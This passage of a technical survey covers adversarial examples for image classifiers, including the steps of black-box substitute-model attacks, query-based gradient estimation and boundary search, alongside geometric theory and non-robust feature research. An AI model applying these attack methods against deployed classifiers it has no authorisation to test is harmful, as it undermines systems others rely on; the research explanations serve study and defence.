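Paniagua and his co-authors compared RisingAttacK with QuadAttacK, the previous best method, on four ImageNet networks using 1,000 images. With 20 targets and 60 rounds on ResNet-50, both succeeded about 83% of the time. RisingAttacK's largest pixel change averaged 0.028, just inside the usual limit of 8/255, while QuadAttacK's averaged 0.108. RisingAttacK took 6.7 seconds per image and QuadAttacK 3.4. With 30 targets, RisingAttacK succeeded on 66% of attempts and QuadAttacK on 21%.

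The new method did not always succeed more often than QuadAttacK. With five targets on ViT-B, a transformer network, it succeeded on 57% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. The team still rates the new method higher here because its overall measure multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. NC State's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, mentions autonomous vehicles and X-ray machines, but the experiments used only digital images and assumed the attacker had each network's parameters.

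### One perturbation for many images or many networks

For a linear classifier, the best perturbation is ε times the signs of the weights for every image. If deep networks behave at all similarly, one fixed pattern should fool them on many different images. Such patterns exist, and researchers call them universal perturbations. An attacker can prepare one in advance and add it to every input without further computation.

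In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built universal perturbations from the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers, looking for the pattern of a given size that disturbs a layer most. Using only 64 images, they found patterns that changed the network's answer on more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images. These patterns also worked on other networks.

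Perturbations made for single images can also transfer, meaning that they cause errors in networks they weren't made for. Szegedy's group split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network on every test digit caused the second to misclassify only 5.9% of them. When the group scaled the perturbations up to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the second network misclassified 43%. Random noise of that size caused 2.7% errors. An attacker who wants transfer should therefore go well past the first network's decision boundary, and can control how far directly with Carlini and Wagner's κ.

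Different models also often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and his co-authors altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that deep networks learn something close to the linear classifier for the same data, though later experiments with mislabelled images suggest a fuller explanation.

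### Attacks without the model

Transfer makes it possible to attack a model that the attacker can't inspect. Biggio's group did this with a substitute malware detector, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version that needs little data:

1. The attacker collects a few plausible inputs and asks the target model to label them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels.
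3. Using the substitute's gradients, the attacker alters the inputs in the directions in which the substitute's answer changes fastest, asks the target to label the results, and retrains the substitute on the larger set. This step repeats several times.
4. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute with any white-box method and submits them to the target.

With 800 labelling requests, this attack fooled models hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of attempts and models hosted by Google on 88.94%. The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, both worked as substitutes for every kind of classifier tested except decision trees.

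Some services return a score with each answer, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient. The attacker raises one input number by a small amount h, lowers it by h from its original value, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h to estimate the slope for that number. This takes two queries per number, so a full gradient for a photograph of 150,528 numbers takes 301,056 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Attackers save queries by changing all the numbers at once in a random pattern. They weight each pattern by how much it raised or lowered the score, and the average over many patterns points roughly along the gradient.

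An attacker who sees only the classifier's final answer can still find the boundary. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier puts in a wrong class, however different it looks from the original, and searches along the line between the two. Each query tests the midpoint of the stretch that contains the boundary and halves that stretch, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker then tries small random changes to the image at that point. The average of the changes that keep the wrong answer, minus the average of those that don't, estimates the direction that leads away from the boundary, further into the wrong class. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches again along the line to the original, and repeats the process to get gradually closer to the original. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who also saw only final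 answers, searched in a similar way.

This search takes many probes when the input has many dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the attacker needs, and averaging N probes improves the alignment by a factor of only about √N. After 1,000 probes of an ImageNet-sized image, the estimate is roughly 86 degrees away from the true direction. Attackers can make slow progress with such an estimate, but they often do better by trying only smooth patterns, which can be described with far fewer numbers.

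### Are linearity and high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear explanation compares the perturbation's effect with the wrong thing. To fool a linear classifier, the attacker has to overcome the score the image already has, so the smallest sufficient ℓ∞ budget is

|s(x)| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

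Goodfellow's argument shows that the denominator grows with n. But if each new pixel adds as much evidence as the old ones, the score grows just as fast and the ratio stays the same. The example of the hypothetical lender with a hundred features has the same weakness, since changing each feature by 0.04 was enough only because the gap stayed at four.

Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of input dimension by enlarging images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the dimension by 51. They trained a linear classifier at each size and measured the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits. The length rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker almost no advantage.

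The test is especially favourable to the objection, because an enlarged digit mostly repeats the same evidence in neighbouring pixels. If the contributions of different pixels partly cancel, the score may grow only in proportion to √n, and the budget an attack needs then shrinks as the dimension rises. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that photographs become easier to attack at higher resolution, which suggests that something similar happens with richer images.

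Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which is easy to see. On real digits, the perturbations that fooled linear classifiers were also easy to see and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the perturbations that fool deep networks look like faint noise.

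Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts. Suppose images vary a lot in a direction that separates the classes and hardly at all in another. The boundary can tilt far towards the second direction and still classify nearly every real image as before, because real images hardly vary that way. In one of their calculations, the variance in the second direction is a millionth of that in the first. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the classifications, yet it brings typical images about six times closer to the boundary. An attacker can cross it by moving an image in the second direction. In their experiments, penalising large weights more strongly during training reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does the same for deep networks.

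Measurements conflict on whether deep networks are nearly linear around an image. Carlini and Wagner followed the target class's score along the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial version, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that the perturbations from iterative attacks line up closely with the direction that a linearised network amplifies most. But many networks consist of a huge number of exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie on different pieces. The path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Mądry's group also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original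 image.

These results are compatible if the score follows a path of many short segments that bends only slightly overall. The score is then not exactly linear, but a linear approximation is still good enough to guide an attack, especially one that recomputes the approximation at every step. Tanay and Griffin's objection also doesn't affect the factor of √n between aligned and random changes, because that factor compares two perturbations of the same image and doesn't depend on the image's own score. But the linear explanation isn't enough to predict which classifiers will fail against invisible changes, because that depends on how close the boundary lies to the data, which neither the number of inputs nor the linearity of the model determines.

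## Two concentric spheres: is vulnerability unavoidable in high dimensions?

If vulnerability depends on how close the decision boundary lies to the data, it matters whether any classifier can keep its boundary far enough away when inputs have many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google Brain studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. It could do this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is more than 1.15, but a network has to learn this rule from examples.

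### Errors that random tests miss

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the altered point always keeps its true class. The attack found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the fully trained network.

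A simpler network helps to explain how this can happen. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If one of them is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis, and if one is below 0.59, the ellipsoid sticks out through the outer sphere. With the full 50 million training points, the network learned 500 acceptable coefficients. With one million, more than 300 of the 500 were outside the range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the network in effect averages the coefficients, and the average was about right. An attacker can instead move the point towards the axes where the coefficients are wrong.

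Even when Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients correctly and then continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which can keep falling while performance on the worst-case inputs declines.

### Almost everything is near the equator

These results rest on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size. A hemisphere is the easiest example. The squares of the n coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. If we call any one direction north, the point's height above or below the equator is therefore typically about 1/√n. On an ordinary globe, half the surface lies more than 30 degrees from the equator. In 500 dimensions, the typical height is 0.045, or 2.6 degrees of latitude, and about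 95% of points lie within five degrees of the equator.

The equator is also the edge of the northern hemisphere, so nearly every southern point is a short step from the north. On the globe, extending the hemisphere southwards by a distance of 0.1 raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. For n dimensions, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a standard lower bound on the share within a distance ε of a hemisphere:

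1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 500 and ε = 0.1, this is 94.8%. The isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all sets covering half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least from such an extension. If a classifier divides the sphere into two equal classes, its boundary must therefore lie near almost every point, whatever its shape.

Small sets behave in a similar way. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, it should gather them in a round cap at one pole. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface ends about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions there is so little surface near the pole that the cap has to extend to within six degrees of the equator, where most of the other points are. Gilmer's group turned this argument into a theorem for any model trained on the spheres. If μ is the error rate on the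 inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. An error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Reducing the rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

The group trained 60 networks of three designs, and in all of them the measured distances were close to the limit for their error rate. So a network can become substantially more robust on this dataset only by making far fewer errors. Avoiding errors altogether is still possible, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between training points.

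A given error rate limits the distance to errors less for real images than for the spheres. For MNIST digits, the Google Brain team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. The team placed these errors at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. A sphere has no such direction because it varies equally in all of them. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, closer than its error rate required.

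### A bound for images

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images occupy a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues derived a bound for the cube that applies to every classifier, including a perfect one. It concerns any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. The probability P that a random image of that class is either misclassified already, or becomes so after a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε, satisfies

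P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the class's highest probability density anywhere in the cube, where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a typo, since the original proof gives π.) The argument is the same as for the sphere. The classifier assigns at least half the cube to other classes, so nearly all of the cube lies within ε of that region. Images safe from attack must lie in the small volume that remains, and the probability that the class places there is at most U times that volume.

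With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. If there are ten equally large classes that don't overlap, U is at least 10 and the bound is at most 93%. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each of the 3,072 numbers by about 4.6 brightness steps. The formula doesn't contain the input dimension n, but the cube's diagonal has length √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as n grows.

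The bound applies even to perfect classifiers because perturbed images keep their original labels, as they do in image benchmarks. If the classes filled the cube, the true boundary between them would also run close to almost every image. Many of the guaranteed "adversarial" perturbations would then change what the image shows, and people would be just as vulnerable as networks.

The bound also weakens quickly as a class occupies less space. If each number in a CIFAR-10 image of some class stays within a range of width 0.9 instead of 1, the class occupies 0.9^3,072 of the cube. U is then at least 4 × 10^140, and the right-hand side is negative until ε reaches about 10. An ε of 10 is equivalent to changing every number by 46 brightness steps, and is twenty times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U is 1. This reflects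 more than a weakness in the proof, because if a classifier looks only at whether one particular pixel is brighter than one half, a change of 8/255 affects its answer only when that pixel is already close to one half.

Shafahi's group considered the data more important than the dimension. They proved that enlarging each MNIST pixel into a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, provided the perturbation is scaled with the image. Normally trained networks were nevertheless much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the group attributed to weak training. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, were far more vulnerable than digits enlarged to 3,136 numbers, with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in photographs than in enlarged digits, so the photographs are more spread out and have a lower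 U.

### What the other theorems assume

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the limit on density with the assumption that a smooth generator produces every image from a list of d random numbers, each of which follows a bell curve. Smooth here means that a change of length r in the list changes the image by at most L times r. If no class contains more than half the images, at least 83% of images lie within a distance 2L of one that the classifier labels differently.

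After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so the perturbation is small by comparison when d is large and L is not. But d counts the independent factors behind the images, such as pose and lighting, and may be far smaller than the number of pixels. With 100 factors and L = 1, the guaranteed perturbation is a fifth of the image's length, much larger than researchers normally allow. The theorem applies to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images.

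They also give a reason why perturbations transfer between models. If two classifiers disagree on only 1% of images and no class is too large, then at least 81% of images each have a perturbation of length 2L that changes both classifiers' answers.

Like Gilmer's group, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody start from the classifier's errors in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), but their result covers a much wider range of spaces. They assume that the inputs follow a concentrated distribution, such as a uniform one on the cube, and that the classifier makes some errors. A short step from the error region then reaches half of all inputs, and a second short step reaches nearly all of them. Since this result uses the error-region definition, it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such perturbations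 in polynomial time when the features vary independently of one another, a condition that real images don't meet because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

In 2019, Elvis Dohmatob extended this line of work to the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, again for classifiers that make some errors. He assumed that the data satisfy a transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn a class's distribution into another that is statistically close to it. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that MNIST may not satisfy this condition, although robustness did drop suddenly in the experiments on it as perturbations grew.

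These theorems all require the data to be spread out. Gilmer's spheres, Shafahi's bounded densities and Fawzi's smooth generator ensure this in different ways, and none of them follows from a large number of pixels alone.

### Classes that occupy tiny regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reversed the question and asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They found that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension. (Their own word is "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel's group uses "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.)

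An image is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. In a ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, for example, the core of points at least 0.1 from the surface makes up about 10⁻²³ of the volume. For most images in a class to be safe, most of them must lie in such a core.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal's team therefore also required that hardly any images of one class lie within 2ε of another class's region. Under both conditions, a robust classifier can be built by assigning to each class its own region and everything within ε of it, then resolving the few overlaps.

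One of their examples uses the same sphere on which Gilmer's networks were vulnerable. The first class lies within 0.1 of one pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, so its density grows without limit towards the pole. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly, and a hyperplane separates the two. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the hyperplane, and almost none of the second class, because nearly all of it lies near the equator. Shafahi's theorem for the sphere gives no information here because the first class has no maximum density.

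Pal and colleagues take human vision as evidence that natural images satisfy conditions of this kind, because people cope well with small perturbations. They prove only that a robust classifier exists and give no general method for training one. Earlier work had shown that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when one exists.

### The same photographs at several resolutions

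In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised, and how localisation changes with resolution. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and images from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the classifier has to identify the generator. They shrank large images to vary the amount of detail while keeping the content the same, whereas earlier studies had compared different datasets or enlarged small images of digits.

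To measure localisation, they fitted the smallest box that contains all the images of a class and is aligned with the directions in which those images vary. They expressed the volume of the box as exp(−λn), where n is the input dimension, so a larger λ means stronger localisation. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the mean side length fell from 0.45 to 0.05. For Food-30, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for ResynthDB from 1.28 to 2.70. The class boxes also shrank relative to a box around the whole dataset.

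Shafahi's bound is not useful at these values. Even with the smallest λ in this list, it gives a positive probability only for perturbations that typically change each number by about half the brightness range. Perturbations that typically changed each number by about 0.02% to 2.6% of that range, depending on the network, were enough to fool the study's networks on 90% of images.

The exact values of λ are less certain than the general finding. Fitting a box in n dimensions requires more than n images, so the team expanded each class to at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing a few hundred originals. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the number of images. At that size, the narrowest sides of the box are probably too short, which would exaggerate the rise in λ. But the bound fails by such a wide margin at 32 by 32 pixels that this problem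 hardly affects the conclusion.

Because of localisation, one might expect classifiers to be more robust at high resolution. The team trained 192 networks on images 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels a side. They used four network designs, each with no defence, adversarial training or one of two filters that clean the image first. They then measured the size of perturbation needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The next table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, converted from the study's mean squared errors. The change per number is a root mean square.

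| Dataset | Change per number, 64 pixels | Change per number, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At the higher resolution, the change an attacker needs in each input value is two to five times smaller. Undefended networks followed the same trend on Food-30. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while that of the images rose by a factor of 6.25. Attacks therefore became easier relative to the length of the image, but an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would fool fewer of the higher-resolution images.

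These figures lie between two simple predictions. If higher resolution merely repeated the same evidence, as with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the change per number would stay the same and the length would rise 6.25 times. If the evidence from different pixels largely cancelled out, so that a linear classifier's score grew only with √n, the length would stay the same. ResynthDB, whose classes differ only in faint traces left by the generators, comes closest to the second. The researchers suggest that dimension matters more when a classifier has to rely on weak cues.

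The study also covered attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. On average, these needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error of untargeted attacks, so their perturbations were about 1.5 to 2 times as long. The extra distortion fell in absolute terms as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel's group proved a matching theorem. If the target class occupies at least a thousandth of the cube, aiming for it adds only about 1.5 to the perturbation's ℓ2 length, whatever the dimension. But like Shafahi's theorem, this one assumes that classes have bounded density, so the measurements are better evidence here than the proof.

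### What remains of the geometric explanation

The 2026 study removes the main reason for thinking that the inevitability theorems describe photographs. The theorems assume that classes are spread out, but real classes are packed into tiny regions, increasingly so as resolution rises. If spread caused vulnerability, attacks should have become harder as resolution rose. But the effect of dimension remains in all three datasets, even in the best-defended networks, so it needs another explanation.

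The classes might be too close together. The condition that Pal's team found sufficient requires separation between classes as well as localisation. The 2026 study did not measure this separation, and Malekzadeh Goradel's group considers the full condition generally intractable to check for real images. Alternatively, robust classifiers may exist at every resolution, but training may fail to find them.

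In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof fixes a single input and uses concentration among the possible rotations of the network's first layer, so it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. For one type of network, in which every first-layer unit sees the whole input, and an input of 150,528 numbers, there is at least a 90% chance that some change of 2.5% of the input's length reverses the answer. For convolutional networks, which scan the image in small patches, the guarantee depends on how many numbers there are at each position, and a colour photograph has only three. Training also changes the weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to networks in use. But it shows that high dimension can cause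 vulnerability through the classifier, even if the data are highly localised.

Malekzadeh Goradel's group leaves the cause open. Their experiments changed the resolution of the data and the networks at the same time, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

### Why large random noise does so little

Gilmer's network classified 20 million random test points correctly, even though misclassified points lay close to them. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them, as Szegedy's group had found on MNIST. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain both observations by the same geometry in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*.

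Suppose a flat boundary passes at a distance ε from an image, so that an attacker needs a perturbation of length ε. Someone else adds random noise, drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. Sutton's group proved that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For 3,072 numbers, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times as long as the attacker's perturbation, and about one in ten million when it is ten times as long. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the boundary, so it has to be roughly √n times as long as the best perturbation, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, before it crosses the boundary regularly. The linear calculation gives the same factor, which *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had also derived.

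A second model shows how high accuracy, vulnerability and resistance to random noise can occur together. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the two centres are only 0.1 apart. In three dimensions, such balls would overlap almost completely, but here a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies fewer than two points in a million. This is because nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the plane that passes through its centre parallel to the boundary, 0.05 away from it. For the same reason, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to fool the classifier on almost every point, while random noise of length 0.5 changes only about four answers in a million.

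This result depends on the small gap of 0.05 between the typical point and the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues let the gap shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, random noise does find errors at a steady rate. A margin large enough to make the classifier accurate and stable in ordinary tests can therefore still be easy for an attacker to cross, and those tests may not reveal this.

The team tested the idea by training networks to distinguish pairs of classes. For CIFAR-10, the median test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient-based attack fooled the networks on 90% of the images. For each vulnerable image, the researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the length that the attack had needed. At least one perturbation succeeded on 0.17% of these images with noise up to twice as long, 2.6% with noise up to five times as long, and 41% at ten times the length.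 On ImageNet, noise up to ten times as long fooled two standard networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of vulnerable images.

These rates are low, but much higher than the formula predicts. At ten times the length, it predicts that 2,000 attempts per image would succeed on about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. The boundary may be curved, other boundaries may lie nearby in different directions, or the attack may have overestimated the shortest distance, which would make the noise longer relative to the true ε than it seemed. The measurements support the theory's general prediction better than its exact numbers.

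Noise was also a poor way to remove adversarial examples. When Sutton's team added large random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks became much less accurate and remained almost as easy to attack.

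## Training on mislabelled images: what networks learn that people do not see

The theorems about high-dimensional geometry do not explain why trained networks place their boundaries so close to real photographs. Another approach is to examine the perturbations. If the change that makes a network classify a bird as a cat is meaningless noise that happens to fool that network, a second network should learn nothing about cats from it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training networks on images whose labels all looked wrong to people.

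### Learning about cats from pictures of birds

The researchers started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For every training image, they picked a new class, used PGD to alter the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so as to push the network towards that class, and then relabelled the image with it. They picked the new class at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they moved every class one place along a fixed list, so that birds were labelled "cat" and cats were labelled "deer". To a person, the images look unchanged and the new labels look like mistakes.

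A new network, trained only on these images, then classified normal photographs. It got 63.3% right in the random version and 43.7% in the fixed version. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the two scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed version is more surprising because every training image labelled "cat" showed a bird. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would label birds as cats and cats as deer, and would get nearly every normal photograph wrong. The new network gave these shifted answers on only 16.2% of photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats. When the team computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct answer 5.8% of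 the time.

The random version is weaker evidence because PGD may add faint traces of visible features, and the random labels don't counteract this leakage. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured it by training a linear classifier on ten features that provably survive small perturbations. The classifier scored 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.81% after training on the fixed version, so leakage can't explain the fixed version's result.

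*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment works even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. A new network, trained only on the 18,768 wrongly labelled images, scored 49.7% on normal photographs. Wallace argued that the labels pass on some of what the first network had learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because passing on the first network's features would not help the second if those features didn't work on normal photographs. The reply is convincing, but Wallace's result shows that perturbations are only one way to transmit those features.

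### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and his co-authors define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y · f as low as possible:

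average of min y · f(x + δ) > 0, with the minimum taken over all permitted perturbations δ.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but its average in the second is negative.

Suppose two independent measurements distinguish cats from dogs, and each is normally distributed within each class. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either one alone classifies 84% of animals correctly, and both have a usefulness of 0.71 in the scaled units. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can reduce the first measurement's usefulness to 0.57. The same budget is enough to move the second measurement from the cat average to the dog average, which reduces its usefulness to −0.71.

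Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the classifier learns to use both measurements. The most accurate classifier adds the first measurement to ten times the second and gets 92% right, but an average cat is only 0.2 from the boundary. Using the first measurement alone lowers accuracy to 84% but increases that distance to 1. Ilyas and colleagues analysed classes with bell-shaped distributions like these and proved that adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in every direction than they do, which reduces the weight on faint, consistent patterns.

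Their formal definition is broader than the idea behind it. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, so by this definition every dataset has such features. The team answers that these combinations could not have produced the experimental result, because an attack would reverse only the useless pattern and the new network would learn nothing that helped on normal photographs.

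### Images rebuilt from robust features

In the companion experiment, the researchers tried to leave the fragile patterns out of the data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the outputs of its last hidden layer for each training image. They then altered an unrelated image until that layer gave nearly the same outputs, and labelled the result with the training image's class. The rebuilt image contains the features that network uses, while anything left over from the unrelated image has no connection with the label. As a control, they rebuilt images from an ordinary network's features.

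| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

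Ordinary training thus gave some robustness once the data had changed, which suggests that the training method is not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. But robust accuracy at the larger budget was less than a third of what adversarial training achieved.

### Transfer, and examples that are "just bugs"

Networks trained on similar data probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that adds cat patterns for one network would also add them for another. This would explain why attacks transfer and why different models so often give the same wrong answer. To test the idea, Ilyas's team trained five network designs on the fixed-label images. The designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network. However, five designs is a small sample, and some might be better at learning from any data.

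Better evidence comes from an attempt to refute the paper's title. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples designed not to transfer. The attack lowers the sum of two losses,

L(f, x′, wrong class) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, true class) over ten other networks fᵢ,

so it looks for an image x′ that fools the target network f while the others still classify it correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target on 98.6% of attempts and a newly trained network, which had played no part in the attack, on 0.8%. Ordinary PGD transferred to such a network on 52.1% of attempts.

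Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-data experiment with these perturbations. The next table gives the share of normal photographs that the new network assigned to the correct class, or to the one after it in the list.

| Perturbations in the training images | Correct class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
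| Nakkiran, PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about the true classes from the non-transferring perturbations, so some adversarial examples do exploit quirks of a single network. The original result also needs qualifying, because with ordinary PGD under the ℓ∞ budget (middle row), the new network learned more from visible shapes than from the hidden patterns.

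The data in a second example from Nakkiran has no fragile features. Every image is nearly all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could still classify the images correctly after changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

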